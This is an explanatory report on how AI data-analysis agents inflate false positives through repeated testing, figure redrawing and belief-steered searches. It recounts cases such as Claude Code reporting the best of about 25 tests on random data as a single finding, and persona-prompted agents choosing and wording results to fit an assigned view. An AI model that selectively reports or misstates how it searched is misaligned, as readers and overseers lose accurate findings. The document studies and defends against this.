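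| Liberty | Maximum number of tests | False positives, 2011 | False positives, 2024 rerun | If the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: choose between two related outcomes and their average | 3 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| B: add ten people per group if the first test is not significant | 2 | 7.7% | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| C: adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 4 | 11.7% | 11.5% | 18.5% |
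| D: run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 4 | 12.6% | 12.8% | 18.5% |
| A and B | 6 | 14.4% | 14.8% | 26.5% |
| A, B and C | 24 | 30.9% | 31.5% | 70.8% |
| All four | 96 | 60.7% | 60.8% | 99.3% |

Any one of these liberties looks fairly harmless alone, but together they multiply the number of possible analyses, because an analyst can combine every outcome with every way of adjusting for gender and every choice of conditions. Correlation between the tests keeps the chance of a false positive well below 99%, but an analyst who uses all four liberties is still more likely than not to find an effect that isn't there.

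A stricter significance threshold helps only partly. At the 0.01 level, the four liberties together gave a false-positive rate of 21.5% instead of the expected 1%.

Larger samples don't help either. Wegener and colleagues repeated the simulation with 200 people per group and still got 60.1%. A p-value already accounts for sample size, so each test has the same 5% chance of a false positive in a large study as in a small one.

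Simmons and colleagues also showed in a real experiment that such liberties can produce a false finding. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song, then asked for their birth dates. After adjusting for the fathers' ages, they found that the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040), even though a song can't change anyone's age.

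Collecting more data after a nonsignificant result raises the false positive rate, and repeating this raises it further. Suppose an analyst starts with ten people per group, tests again after adding each new person per group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. When there is no real effect, this procedure gives a false positive 22% of the time. The risk is a concern for studies with simulated participants, because an agent can add more of them whenever a result is not significant.

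### How one test can mislead

Few researchers run 96 tests, and an agent's log may show that it ran only one. As Gelman and Loken argue, running a single test does not protect against false findings if different data would have led to a different test.

In one of their examples, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a maths test depending on whether its questions are about health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to decide how to divide people on a seven-point scale of party identification, and what to do with independents. There is a sensible reason for almost any choice, so the researcher can make choices that suit the data and reach a significant result without feeling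 that they are fishing for one.

Suppose there is no effect, and the sample has equal numbers of men and women. A researcher looks at the averages, sees a stronger pattern among the women, and tests only them. If the pattern had been stronger among the men, the researcher would have tested them instead. This gives the same result as running both tests and reporting the better one, so the false-positive rate is 9.75% rather than 5%. With ten groups, it would be 40%. An agent that plots the data and then tests a pattern it noticed in the plot has the same problem.

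Gelman and Loken acknowledge that criticising researchers for tests they never ran may seem unfair, and they don't want researchers to stop exploring. In their own work, they have often found patterns by looking at the data first. They think the problem is much smaller when effects are large and measurements are precise.

Researchers can rerun an agent on different data to see what it would do, whereas they can only guess what a human analyst would have done. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, ran GPT-5.2-Codex on datasets in which they had shuffled each column separately, destroying any relationship between them. The agent still sometimes reported a strong relationship. In some of these cases it had misinterpreted statistical significance, and in others it had tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

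### How selection exaggerates real effects

Selection also distorts estimates of real effects. Suppose the app really raises reading scores by two points, but the study is so small that the standard error is also two points. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 3.9 points, to be significant. Any significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least 1.96 times the true effect.

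The average exaggeration is larger still. In units of the standard error, the estimates follow a normal distribution centred on 1, and the average of those above 1.96 is

1 + φ(0.96) / (1 − Φ(0.96)) = 1 + 0.252 / 0.169 ≈ 2.5,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is its cumulative distribution. A typical significant result would credit the app with about five points instead of two. Only about 17% of such studies would reach significance at all, and in about 1% of those, the app would appear to make reading worse.

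The average of all the estimates, significant or not, would still be two points. The exaggeration comes entirely from leaving out the others.

Better data make significant estimates less exaggerated. If the true effect is two standard errors, significant estimates average about 1.4 times the truth, and if it is three, they average about 1.1 times. Searching through subgroups makes the exaggeration worse because smaller samples have larger standard errors. A subgroup with a quarter of the pupils has about twice the standard error, so an effect of two standard errors in the whole school is only one in the subgroup. An agent that finds nothing in the full data and turns to subgroups is therefore more likely to exaggerate any effect it finds there.

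Choosing the largest estimate can exaggerate an effect just as much, even without a significance threshold. If the app's true effect is one standard error in each of ten separate subgroups, the largest of the ten estimates will also average about 2.5 times the true effect.

### Claude Code and a dataset of noise

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Adam Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, data on 100 people and asking whether there were any interesting patterns. Within a few minutes, the agent reported that people with more education take part in fewer leisure activities each month (correlation −0.23, p = 0.019). It added a graph and a second test, in which people with no formal education reported nearly 2.5 times as many activities as those with undergraduate degrees (p = 0.007).

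Kucharski had simulated the people. The dataset contained five demographic characteristics and six behavioural measures, all of them random noise.

When Kucharski pointed out that the agent had compared a lot of things, it said it had run about 25 tests. It multiplied the p-value by 25, a standard correction, and got 0.475, which is far from significant. It also said it had chosen the two education groups for the second test because they were the most extreme.

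The original result would not be unusual if there were no real effects. In 25 independent tests on pure noise, there is a 72% chance of at least one significant result, and the smallest p-value will be 0.019 or lower 38% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests requires an accurate count, and here the count is uncertain. The agent said it had examined all pairwise correlations, but 11 variables form 55 pairs, so either it skipped many of them or its count was wrong.

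Kucharski then started a new session with the same data and question. This time, the agent reported that women take part in twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. This result is hard to explain by the number of comparisons alone, because even 55 independent tests would produce a p-value that small by chance in only about one in 180 datasets.

Kucharski doesn't explain this result. The agent may have used an unsuitable test, searched much more widely than it reported, or got the number wrong, or the result may be a rare coincidence. The two sessions are also inconsistent. If the agent had checked every pair in the first session, it should have found the difference between men and women, yet it called the education result the strongest in the data.

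The second session also reported that more screen time went with less physical activity among young adults (correlation −0.26) but with more among people over 70 (+0.17). It suggested implications for public health advice but gave no p-values for this pattern. If the four age groups had about 25 people each, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction, so it could explain both results.

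This example covers only one dataset and two sessions. Kucharski asked for interesting patterns, so it was reasonable for the agent to look widely. Its mistake was to report the best result from a search as if it came from a single test. The agent could correct this as soon as Kucharski objected, but many users wouldn't know to object.

### What agents change

Analysts' time used to limit such searches, and agents remove most of that limit. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that the limit also kept the number of analyses at least partly manageable for reviewers. Kucharski's first analysis took a few minutes and a few thousand tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

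Earlier projects in which many human analysts examined the same data, such as one with 29 teams and another with 73, needed months or years of coordination. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used AI agents to collect 4,946 complete analyses of three datasets, with a limit of 60 minutes for each analysis. They warn that selective reporting becomes easy when defensible analyses are this easy to produce.

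Older estimates of the damage from p-hacking may be too low for agents. Stefan and Schönbrodt assumed that researchers would not automate their search and would know only a few methods. They simulated an analyst who adjusts for different background variables, but left out most combinations because trying them all would require automation. With ten variables, their analyst runs 20 tests, whereas an agent can write a short loop that runs all 1,024 combinations. Many of those tests would be highly correlated, so the false-positive rate would not rise in proportion to the number of tests, but the agent could run the same loop for every outcome and subgroup.

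Users can start a large search without realising it. Daley and colleagues report that an experimenter at Meta asked the company's A/B-testing agent whether any seven-day period had a significant result. A four-week experiment contains 22 such periods. Testing only the four non-overlapping weeks would give a false-positive rate of 18.5% if they were independent, and testing the other 18 periods as well would raise it further.

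Quick searches can also be very useful. When the same agent investigated a strange metric, it found in ten minutes that the system was counting some data twice, which Daley and colleagues think would otherwise have taken a day to find. This case differs because someone can check whether a system counts data twice. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* makes a similar distinction between agents that write software, which can quickly test each program, and agents that analyse data, which usually can't run a new experiment to test a finding.

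Testing a finding on new data is the best check, provided that people report the failures too. In simulations by Wegener and colleagues, an analyst who took all four liberties got the same false result twice, with the same method and in the same direction, in only 5.7% of pairs of studies. But when the analyst ran ten studies, at least two agreed in this way 86% of the time. Few human researchers have the resources to run ten studies and hide eight, but an analyst using simulated participants may be able to do so in an afternoon.

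*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that agents could make selective analysis both easier to do and much harder to detect. Complete session logs should help with detection, because they include abandoned tests that a human analyst might forget. But readers usually see the report, not the log, and each log covers only one session. Someone who read only the log of Kucharski's second session would not know that the first session had found something else.

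## How redrawing figures can turn noise into a finding

An agent can search a dataset thoroughly while running only one statistical test. It redraws a figure until a pattern appears, then tests that pattern. Counting the tests in the log won't reveal this search, because the agent did it by redrawing figures.

### The figure loop

In S-Researcher, the visualization agent starts each figure with a specification of the chart, then writes the plotting code. It redraws the figure after each round of comments from the review agent. Wang and colleagues apply the same stopping rule to figures as to statistics: the findings must be coherent and well supported.

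Many comments concern faults that don't affect the result, such as an axis with no label or the wrong unit, or overlapping text. An agent can fix these repeatedly without making a false finding more likely.

Other changes affect what the figure appears to show. If two groups have average scores of 70 and 72, their bars look almost equal when the vertical axis starts at zero, but one is twice as tall as the other when it starts at 68. Smoothing can make noise look like a trend. In a seven-day moving average, neighbouring points share six of their seven days, so even pure noise rises and falls gradually. The agent can also change the width of a histogram's bins or plot only some of the data or groups.

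Changing a chart's axis can change which pattern the agent decides to test, although it can't alter a test's p-value. Dropping groups or redrawing the bins can also change the numbers that go into the test. A seemingly cosmetic comment can prompt some of these changes. For example, if the reviewer complains that a chart with six groups is cluttered, the agent may keep only the two with the clearest contrast.

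Even when an effect is real, the choice of what to plot can greatly change how large it looks. In S-Researcher's simulation of how culture spreads, the average similarity between pairs of agents rose from about 0.20 to 0.24 over 100 rounds. In the same runs, the share of neighbouring pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6 rose from 12% to 50%.

The stopping rule favours figures that show a pattern. The loop can end at a steady rise in the expected direction because it looks coherent, but the reviewer is more likely to ask for another version of a figure with six bars of similar height, which looks like an unfinished analysis. A reviewer could accept "no clear difference" as a coherent finding, but Wang and colleagues don't mention any instruction to do so.

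A system can check figures without rewarding patterns. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, describe one whose plot validator runs checks in code and doesn't look at the image. For example, it checks that axis labels include units and that efficiencies lie between 0 and 1. It also raises a red flag if real and simulated data differ more than fivefold, but only in control regions, which physicists use to check their model of the background. The agents build and review their figures before they are allowed to see the real data in the region where a signal would appear, so they can't adjust the figures to produce one.

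### Testing the pattern that the figure suggested

Suppose a district compares average reading scores at six large schools that are equally good. Each average has a standard error of one point. An agent plots the averages as bars, picks the highest and the lowest, and runs an ordinary test on those two schools.

The standard error of the difference between two averages is √2, or about 1.41 points, so the test counts any gap above 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.77 points as significant. If the agent had chosen the two schools in advance, chance would produce such a gap 5% of the time. But the highest and lowest of six averages are about 2.5 points apart on average even when only chance separates them. The probability that they are more than w points apart is

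1 − 6 ∫ φ(x) [Φ(x + w) − Φ(x)]⁵ dx,

where x is the lowest average, measured from the true one, and the bracket is the probability that another school's average falls within w points above it. For w = 2.77, the result is 0.366, so the agent will find a false difference about 37% of the time. To bring this down to 5%, it would have to require a gap of about 4.0 points.

The general mistake is using the same data to find a pattern and to test it. The test assumes that the two schools could have turned out close together or far apart, but the agent picked them because they were far apart. New scores from the same two schools would give a fair test, as would scores the agent had set aside before it drew any figures. The false-positive rate would then be 5%, and half of the false positives would run opposite to the original pattern.

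*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) describes how this happens in ordinary work. An analyst with census data looks at charts of gender and then salaries, and links the two so that selecting a salary group changes the gender chart. Eventually she notices a difference and runs a t-test on it. That is her only explicit test, but the paper argues that her earlier looks at the data involved implicit tests that also raise the risk of a false discovery.

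### How many visual insights are false

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured this risk in people in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*. Participants explored synthetic datasets with charts and reported what they found. Because the data were synthetic, the researchers knew which relationships were real, and more than 60% of the reported insights were false. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes the participants as 28 moderately experienced analysts.

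The share of false insights depends partly on how many real relationships a dataset contains, so 60% isn't a general error rate. The instructions probably matter too. Sarma et al. (2024) note that Zgraggen's participants got an open-ended request for "any reliable observations", while people given specific tasks in another study got about 20% of the answers wrong. Kucharski's request to Claude Code for interesting patterns was also open-ended.

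Zgraggen and colleagues also found that a confirmatory analysis did about as well as one that used a separate validation dataset if it counted every visual comparison, including those that led to no insight. Counting every comparison would be difficult with an agent. A log can record every figure the agent drew, but one chart of six schools contains 15 possible pairwise comparisons, and the log may not show which of them influenced the agent.

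It is still reasonable to explore data with charts. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, recall the statistician John Tukey's view that it is "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed.

### The lineup test

The lineup test avoids the need to count comparisons. The statisticians Andreas Buja, Hadley Wickham and their colleagues developed it in 2009 and 2010, modelling it on the police lineup. The tester generates null datasets, plots them, and hides the plot of the real data among them (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010, *Graphical Inference for Infovis*). An observer who has never seen the data tries to pick out the real plot. With 19 null plots and one real one, a random guess is right one time in 20, so a correct pick corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

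For the six schools, the tester could shuffle pupils between schools 19 times and draw a bar chart each time. The highest and lowest bars in a shuffled chart are typically about 2.5 points apart, so a three-point gap in the real chart wouldn't stand out. Chance is as likely to produce a striking pair in a shuffled chart as in the real one, so the tester doesn't need to know how many pairs the observer compared.

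Null plots are also useful for practice. Wickham and colleagues show nine simulated histograms of how accurately 500 people performed nine tasks. Every level of accuracy was equally likely in the simulation, so the peaks and dips are noise, but it is easy to tell stories about them. If such a histogram has ten bars, each should contain 50 people on average, but the tallest will typically have about 61 and the shortest about 39.

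Using more observers can strengthen the test. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) defines the p-value as the probability that at least as many observers as actually did would pick the real plot by chance. If two of five independent observers pick it, the p-value is about 0.023.

A successful pick shows only that the real data look different from the null data, so the null data must accurately represent what would be seen if there were no effect. If pupils in the same class have similar scores, shuffling individual pupils breaks up the classes and makes the null charts too even. The real chart could then stand out even if the schools are equally good. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) notes that the tester must specify the null hypothesis, or at least a way to generate null data, in advance. A failed pick is weak evidence that there is no effect, since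 a real effect may be too small to see.

### What a lineup for agents would need

Each lineup needs a new observer, because anyone who has seen the data may recognise the real plot. New observers are easier to find with agents, since a new session has no memory of the last one. But the tester must keep the research question, the plan, the code and any revealing titles or file names out of that session. Wickham and colleagues recommend that the person who shows the plots shouldn't know which one is real either. In an agent pipeline, a short program could shuffle the plots and record the real one's position.

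The null data also need to go through the same figure loop as the real data. Suppose the agent has cut the chart of six schools down to the highest and lowest. If it then draws the same two schools from shuffled data, they will be only about 1.1 points apart on average, compared with 2.5 in the real chart, so the real chart will often stand out even though it contains only noise. The tester can avoid this by fixing the chart's design before seeing the results, or by running the full loop separately on all 19 null datasets. The second option would be very tedious for a person, but for agents it mostly takes computing time.

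The observer should get one pick, and the tester should report it whatever the outcome. Trying another lineup after a failure makes a correct pick by chance more likely. Asking more copies of the same model may add very little evidence. If the real data contain only noise, the probability that five independent observers all pick their plot is about one in three million, but for five copies that always choose the same panel it is one in 20.

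There is some precedent for using a machine in this role. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) compared a computer vision model with people's results on 1,092 lineups. Each lineup contained one true plot of residuals, the differences between data and a fitted model, among 19 null plots. The human experiment also included 24 lineups with very obvious patterns, as attention checks, and 36 that consisted entirely of null plots. With agents, the obvious lineups would show whether the agent can see a pattern at all, and the all-null lineups would show which features of noise lead it to pick a plot.

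The lineup's p-value is valid even if the agent reads charts badly. Since the real plot's position is random, an observer that always picks the third panel will succeed only one time in 20 when the data are noise. Poor chart reading only makes the test miss real effects. In the ordinary figure loop, a reviewer that misreads a chart may approve a false finding.

### How well models read charts

Recent measurements suggest that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often misread charts. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 2,650 multiple-choice questions about multi-panel scientific figures. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got 73.4% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

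Models often misread figures even when they answered correctly. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to grade the explanations for 251 questions and found explicit factual errors in 8% to 57% of correct answers, depending on the model. One model identified the right state of a protein but read a fall of about 6 percentage points as about 10. A review agent's correct verdict on a figure is therefore weak evidence that it read the figure correctly.

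Every model made more errors in reading, comparing or calculating values than in identifying which object or condition a panel showed. Still, on 57 questions, telling Qwen3.5-35B-A3B which object and condition to look at raised its rate of correct readings by about 23 points. Showing it enlarged sections of the image without that information helped little.

Models are also vulnerable to the choices that an agent makes when it redraws a figure. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, drew 800 pairs of charts, with one faithful and one misleading version of the same data. They asked ten models the same question about both versions, with seven ordered answers such as "slight increase" and "strong increase". Their score is the average of

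|M − G| − |O − G|,

where G is the position of the correct answer on the scale, O is the model's answer for the faithful chart and M is its answer for the misleading one. Subtracting the error on the faithful chart separates the effect of the design from the model's ordinary mistakes.

Inverting the vertical axis had the largest effect. It moved eight of the ten models an average of about two steps or more further from the truth, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash moved by less than half a step. An agent is unlikely to invert an axis by accident, so truncated axes are more relevant here. Their effects were smaller, with an increase of 0.38 steps for GPT-4o, at most 0.66 for any model, and almost none for the two Gemini models.

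Mahbub and colleagues gave the models no hint that a chart might be misleading. *True (VIS) Lies* (2026) argues that misleading charts are most likely to do harm when the viewer has no reason to be on guard, as here. In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) collected 2,604 real charts labelled with 12 types of misleading design and found that detecting the problem "remains highly challenging" for models even when they are looking for it.

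These studies didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better. Models have improved quickly at at least one related task, reading exact values off a plot. In *Material Database Agent*, a 2026 comparison, the 2024 model Claude Opus 3 misread temperatures from a published plot by about 186 kelvin on average. A model's error was closely related to its score on a general test of image understanding, on which newer models do very well.

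A pipeline can avoid much of the problem because it already has the numbers behind its figures. *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026) cites evidence that models check scientific claims substantially better from tables than from equivalent charts. Mahbub and colleagues found that having one agent write out the chart's data and axis settings before another answered the question cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's deception score from 0.099 to 0.024. The review agent could use the image to check the layout and the table to check the finding. But reading the data accurately doesn't reveal how the agent searched for the finding. A reviewer can correctly read the gap between the highest and lowest schools without knowing that the agent selected those two from six.

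A model may also misread a figure if it has been told what the figure should show. *See or Recall* (2025) describes a chart question that mentions the oil price in 2015, which a model can answer from memory without seeing the chart. A reviewer that has read the hypothesis could describe the expected pattern instead of the plotted one. One precaution is to have a separate session describe the figure before it is given the hypothesis.

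### Finding patterns in noise

Even a model that reads the data correctly may see a pattern where there is none. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked five models to explain the regularity in short series of numbers. For 100 random series, the models said the numbers were random only 12.8% of the time on average. When the models were told they could give this answer if they found no significant regularity, the rate rose to 75.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved much less than the others, from 17% to 30%.

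The original question contained the assumption that a regularity existed, so the errors partly reflect the models following instructions. But a review loop can contain the same assumption. Ishikawa and colleagues also used o3, one of the models, to grade the answers, and it rejected its own explanations for 48 of the 100 random series. The grading prompt included how the numbers had been generated, which a reviewer of real data wouldn't know.

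*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on text tasks. In one task, two groups had the same ratio of good to bad behaviour, but the models read twice as many statements about one group. The models chose a teammate from the group with fewer statements 15% of the time, compared with 46% for people. This is weak evidence of an error, because it can be reasonable to prefer the group whose good record is supported by more statements.

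In another task, Mai and colleagues asked participants to read about events that might or might not be connected and rate the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant uncertain. People gave an average of 4.34 and GPT-5.2 gave 6.24. When the researchers added evidence against a connection, GPT-5.2's rating fell to 2.55, so the model could use contrary evidence when it had some. A figure loop that discards the versions without a pattern removes that kind of evidence before the final review.

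## How expectations steer what agents run and report

When there is no real effect, a search for significant results is as likely to find a harm as a benefit. An expectation pushes the search towards one of them. If a head teacher tells an agent that the reading app works, the agent may try different analyses, choose a different one to report, or describe the same numbers more favourably. Researchers have to measure these changes separately. For example, comparing the agent's estimates won't reveal a change that affects only its wording.

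### The persona experiment

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* describes an experiment in which agents received personas, short instructions that assign a role or point of view. The researchers chose four questions on which published studies disagree, and a dataset for each.

| Question | Data | Opposing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | International Social Survey Programme: about 152,000 people in five waves, 1985–2016 | Pro- and anti-immigration |
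| Does coffee affect health? | A US health and nutrition survey: adults, 2013–2023 | Pro- and anti-coffee |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | A US survey of risky behaviour: about 51,000 high school students, 2019–2023 | Believer and sceptic |
| Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | American Gut Project: 5,912 participants | Believer and sceptic |

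Each persona was a short paragraph. The anti-immigration one described a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and thinks the evidence generally shows that immigration undermines support for redistribution. All the personas ended with the same request to analyse the data rigorously, and none included an instruction to p-hack or reach a particular result. But the immigration personas also included instructions to approach the analysis from the stated perspective and for the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible and important.

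The researchers ran 20 agents for each persona on each question, or 160 in total, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten specifications and could look back at all its earlier results before deciding what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. A separate agent reviewed the reports, and the researchers compared only those that passed. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so all 160 cost less than $300.

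### Which analyses the agents try

In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical average results on all four questions. The gap grew over the following rounds. The personas apparently had little effect until the agents had results to react to.

On the immigration question, an agent could measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (recent net migration). With other choices held equal, using a stock measure cut the odds of a positive conclusion (that immigration raises support for welfare) to about a ninth, while using a flow measure multiplied them by about five.

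The pro-immigration agents' odds of using a flow measure were about twice those of the anti-immigration agents, and their odds of using a stock measure were about 40% lower. Across these and other choices, the more the pro-immigration agents favoured a choice, the more positive its results tended to be (rank correlation 0.72).

The agents are more likely to have tried both kinds of measure and done more with the one that gave the expected answer than to have preferred flows on principle. A pro-immigration scientist might have good reasons to prefer flows regardless of the results, but an agent with that preference would have used them from the start, and the gap would have appeared in the first round.

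In one example from the agents' notes, two agents with opposite personas ran much the same simple regression, which pooled people from all countries, and both got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent described the effect as "consistently negative". It estimated, for example, that support for public healthcare falls by 0.2 percentage points for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population.

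The pro-immigration agent noted that its estimates were mostly negative but not significant, and suspected that they reflected other differences between countries. It decided to add fixed effects for country and survey wave, which remove stable differences between countries and changes shared by all countries. The estimate then depends on how each country changed relative to the others.

Many statisticians would agree with the pro-immigration agent's objection, because countries with many immigrants differ from other countries in many ways. The problem is that only the agent with the unwelcome result raised it, much like the school's analyst who looks for mistyped scores only after a disappointing result.

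Adding fixed effects didn't reliably help the pro-immigration side. Across all the specifications that passed review, it made a positive conclusion somewhat less likely. But an agent doesn't have to know in advance which choices will favour its assigned belief, because it can try several, look at the results, and build on the ones that fit.

### Which analysis they report

The agents widened the gap again when they chose which result to report. On all four questions, the reported results were, on average, closer to the agents' assigned beliefs than the results of their last round.

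On immigration, the two sides' reported estimates differed by 0.020 on average. For each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the pro-immigration agents' estimate of the change in support for welfare was two percentage points higher than the other side's. For a five-point rise, their estimates would differ by ten points.

Human researchers with opposing views differed slightly more than the agents did. In an earlier project, many teams had analysed data from the same survey, and the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams (42 in total) was 0.028. Nobody assigned the human researchers their views, so other differences between the teams may explain part of that gap. The agents differed only in their personas, so the personas are the only plausible cause of the agents' gap (p = 0.00018).

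The agents' results differed far more in statistical significance than the human teams' did. The average results of the two groups of agents were 5.7 standard errors apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A result needs to be only 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. A reader who looked only at the p-values would think the agents had found strong evidence for opposite conclusions.

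Still, the agents did not simply report the most favourable number they could find. The middle 95% of estimates from all specifications that passed review spanned 0.040. If each side had reported results from its own end of that range, the gap between them would have been about twice as large.

The researchers also repeated the immigration experiment after randomly shuffling the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey wave, which broke any real link between immigration and attitudes. The two sides still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008 (p = 0.000001). With no real effect to find, the gap must come from how the agents searched and which results they chose to report.

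The gap between the two sides on the shuffled data is 40% of the gap on the original data. Both sides had the same data, so the whole gap comes from their choices, and the other 60% can't be read as the truth about immigration. The gap is probably larger on the original data because stock and flow measures point in different directions there, which gave both sides more to choose from.

Two other reruns of the immigration experiment gave similar gaps. One used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, instead of Claude Code. In the other, the researchers fixed the estimand in advance by telling every agent to report the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined score for welfare support. Those agents could no longer choose between stocks and flows, or between welfare questions, but they could still vary the sample, control variables and statistical method. Fixing the estimand is therefore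 not enough to stop an expectation from affecting the result.

### How the verdict is worded

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied almost the same question with data from the same survey programme but reached a different conclusion. They had Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 test whether greater immigration reduces support for social policy. Each run ended with a written verdict on the hypothesis.

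Each agent did 20 runs under each of three sets of instructions. One was neutral. Another told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The third stated no belief but told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, includes the full task instructions and a breakdown of the estimates.

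| Agent | Instructions | Share of estimates that were negative and significant | Runs that declared support for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Stated belief | 18.6% | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Select supporting results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Stated belief | 26.5% | 4 of 20 |
| Codex | Select supporting results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

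The stated belief had no clear effect on the estimates or the verdicts. Claude Code declared support in five of 20 runs instead of two of 20, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 41% of the time. A comparison this small would usually miss a real increase from 10% to 25%, so this isn't strong evidence that beliefs have no effect on verdicts.

The belief may have changed which analyses the agents ran, although not in a direction that favoured it. Claude Code included Italy in 95% of its specifications instead of 58%, along with several other countries. Codex used fixed effects for both country and year in 65% instead of 36%. None of these changes is individually distinguishable from chance. Neither agent clearly shifted towards the choices that anti-immigration researchers had made in the human project.

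The anti-immigration third of the human teams had a slightly more negative average estimate than the neutral third (−0.013 against −0.001, in standard deviations). But this difference didn't carry over to their conclusions, as only two of the 24 teams in each group declared support for the hypothesis.

The instruction to select supporting results had the opposite effect on Claude Code. Its estimates changed little, but the number of runs in which it declared support rose from two to 18. Codex's verdicts barely changed. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, the bias lies in interpretation rather than estimation.

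That conclusion depends on how they measured the estimates. Claude Code ran about 53 specifications in a typical neutral run, and the comparison averages over all of them. Nearly a fifth of these were negative and significant, so a typical neutral run already contained about ten results that an agent could cite as support for a negative effect. An agent can reverse its verdict by citing only those ten, without changing the average. The apparent change in interpretation may therefore be largely a change in which results the agent selects, the same step that widened the gap in the persona experiment.

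In some runs, agents did interpret the results more loosely. One described a p-value of 0.10 as support. After seeing the results, another added a rule that it was enough for 16 of 18 effects to point in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of the change to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance what would count as support, such as a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule, and none of those 11 runs declared support. Under the instruction to select supporting results, only eight plans contained one, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule declared support.

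However, the counts also imply that a written rule gave little protection. Since 18 runs declared support, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two, which may be the more important change, because a rule can't affect the verdict if the agent ignores it in the conclusion.

The instruction openly asked for a biased selection, so Claude Code arguably did what it was told. That doesn't help a reader who sees the verdict but not the instruction. The 73 human teams in the original project also showed a gap between results and verdicts. The share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

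### Why the two studies disagree

A stated belief clearly changed the estimates in one study but had no visible effect in the other. The studies share a topic and a data source, but they differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, with a rerun on GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
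| Beliefs compared | Pro-immigration with anti-immigration | Anti-immigration with none |
| Mentions of the belief | At the start, with a reminder in every round | At the start |
| Order of work | Ten rounds, each informed by earlier results | A written plan before any analysis |
| Earlier evidence, according to the instructions | Favours the persona's side | A previous study found no general effect |
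| Estimate compared | The one the agent chose to report | The average of everything it ran |

Repeated search is probably the main explanation. In the persona experiment, the gap was near zero in the first round, when the agents chose their specifications before seeing any results. If the experiment had stopped there, its result would have matched that of Alizadeh and colleagues, whose agents had to write their plans before running anything.

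The number of specifications can't explain the difference by itself. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code still ran about 43 specifications per run with the stated belief, more than enough to produce a gap if only quantity mattered. In the persona experiment, though, each set of results influenced the next set of analyses. The planned runs had much less of this feedback, though they may have had some, since Claude Code ran far more specifications than it had planned.

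The prompts are harder to rule out. Every new round began with an instruction for the agent to recall its perspective, so the ten reminders, rather than the ten sets of results, could have widened the gap. The instructions also listed seven kinds of choices to vary and noted that different control variables can change the sign of an effect. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to carry out the plan as written and not to tune the results. They also described the task as a test of whether the earlier null finding was robust, which may have counteracted the stated belief.

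The choice of comparison probably explains part of the difference, since comparing two opposite beliefs should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. An anti-immigration belief may also have been unable to shift the results much further, because Claude Code's neutral runs already produced about five times as many significant negative estimates as positive ones. If most of the gap in the persona experiment came from the pro-immigration agents, testing only the anti-immigration belief would miss most of it.

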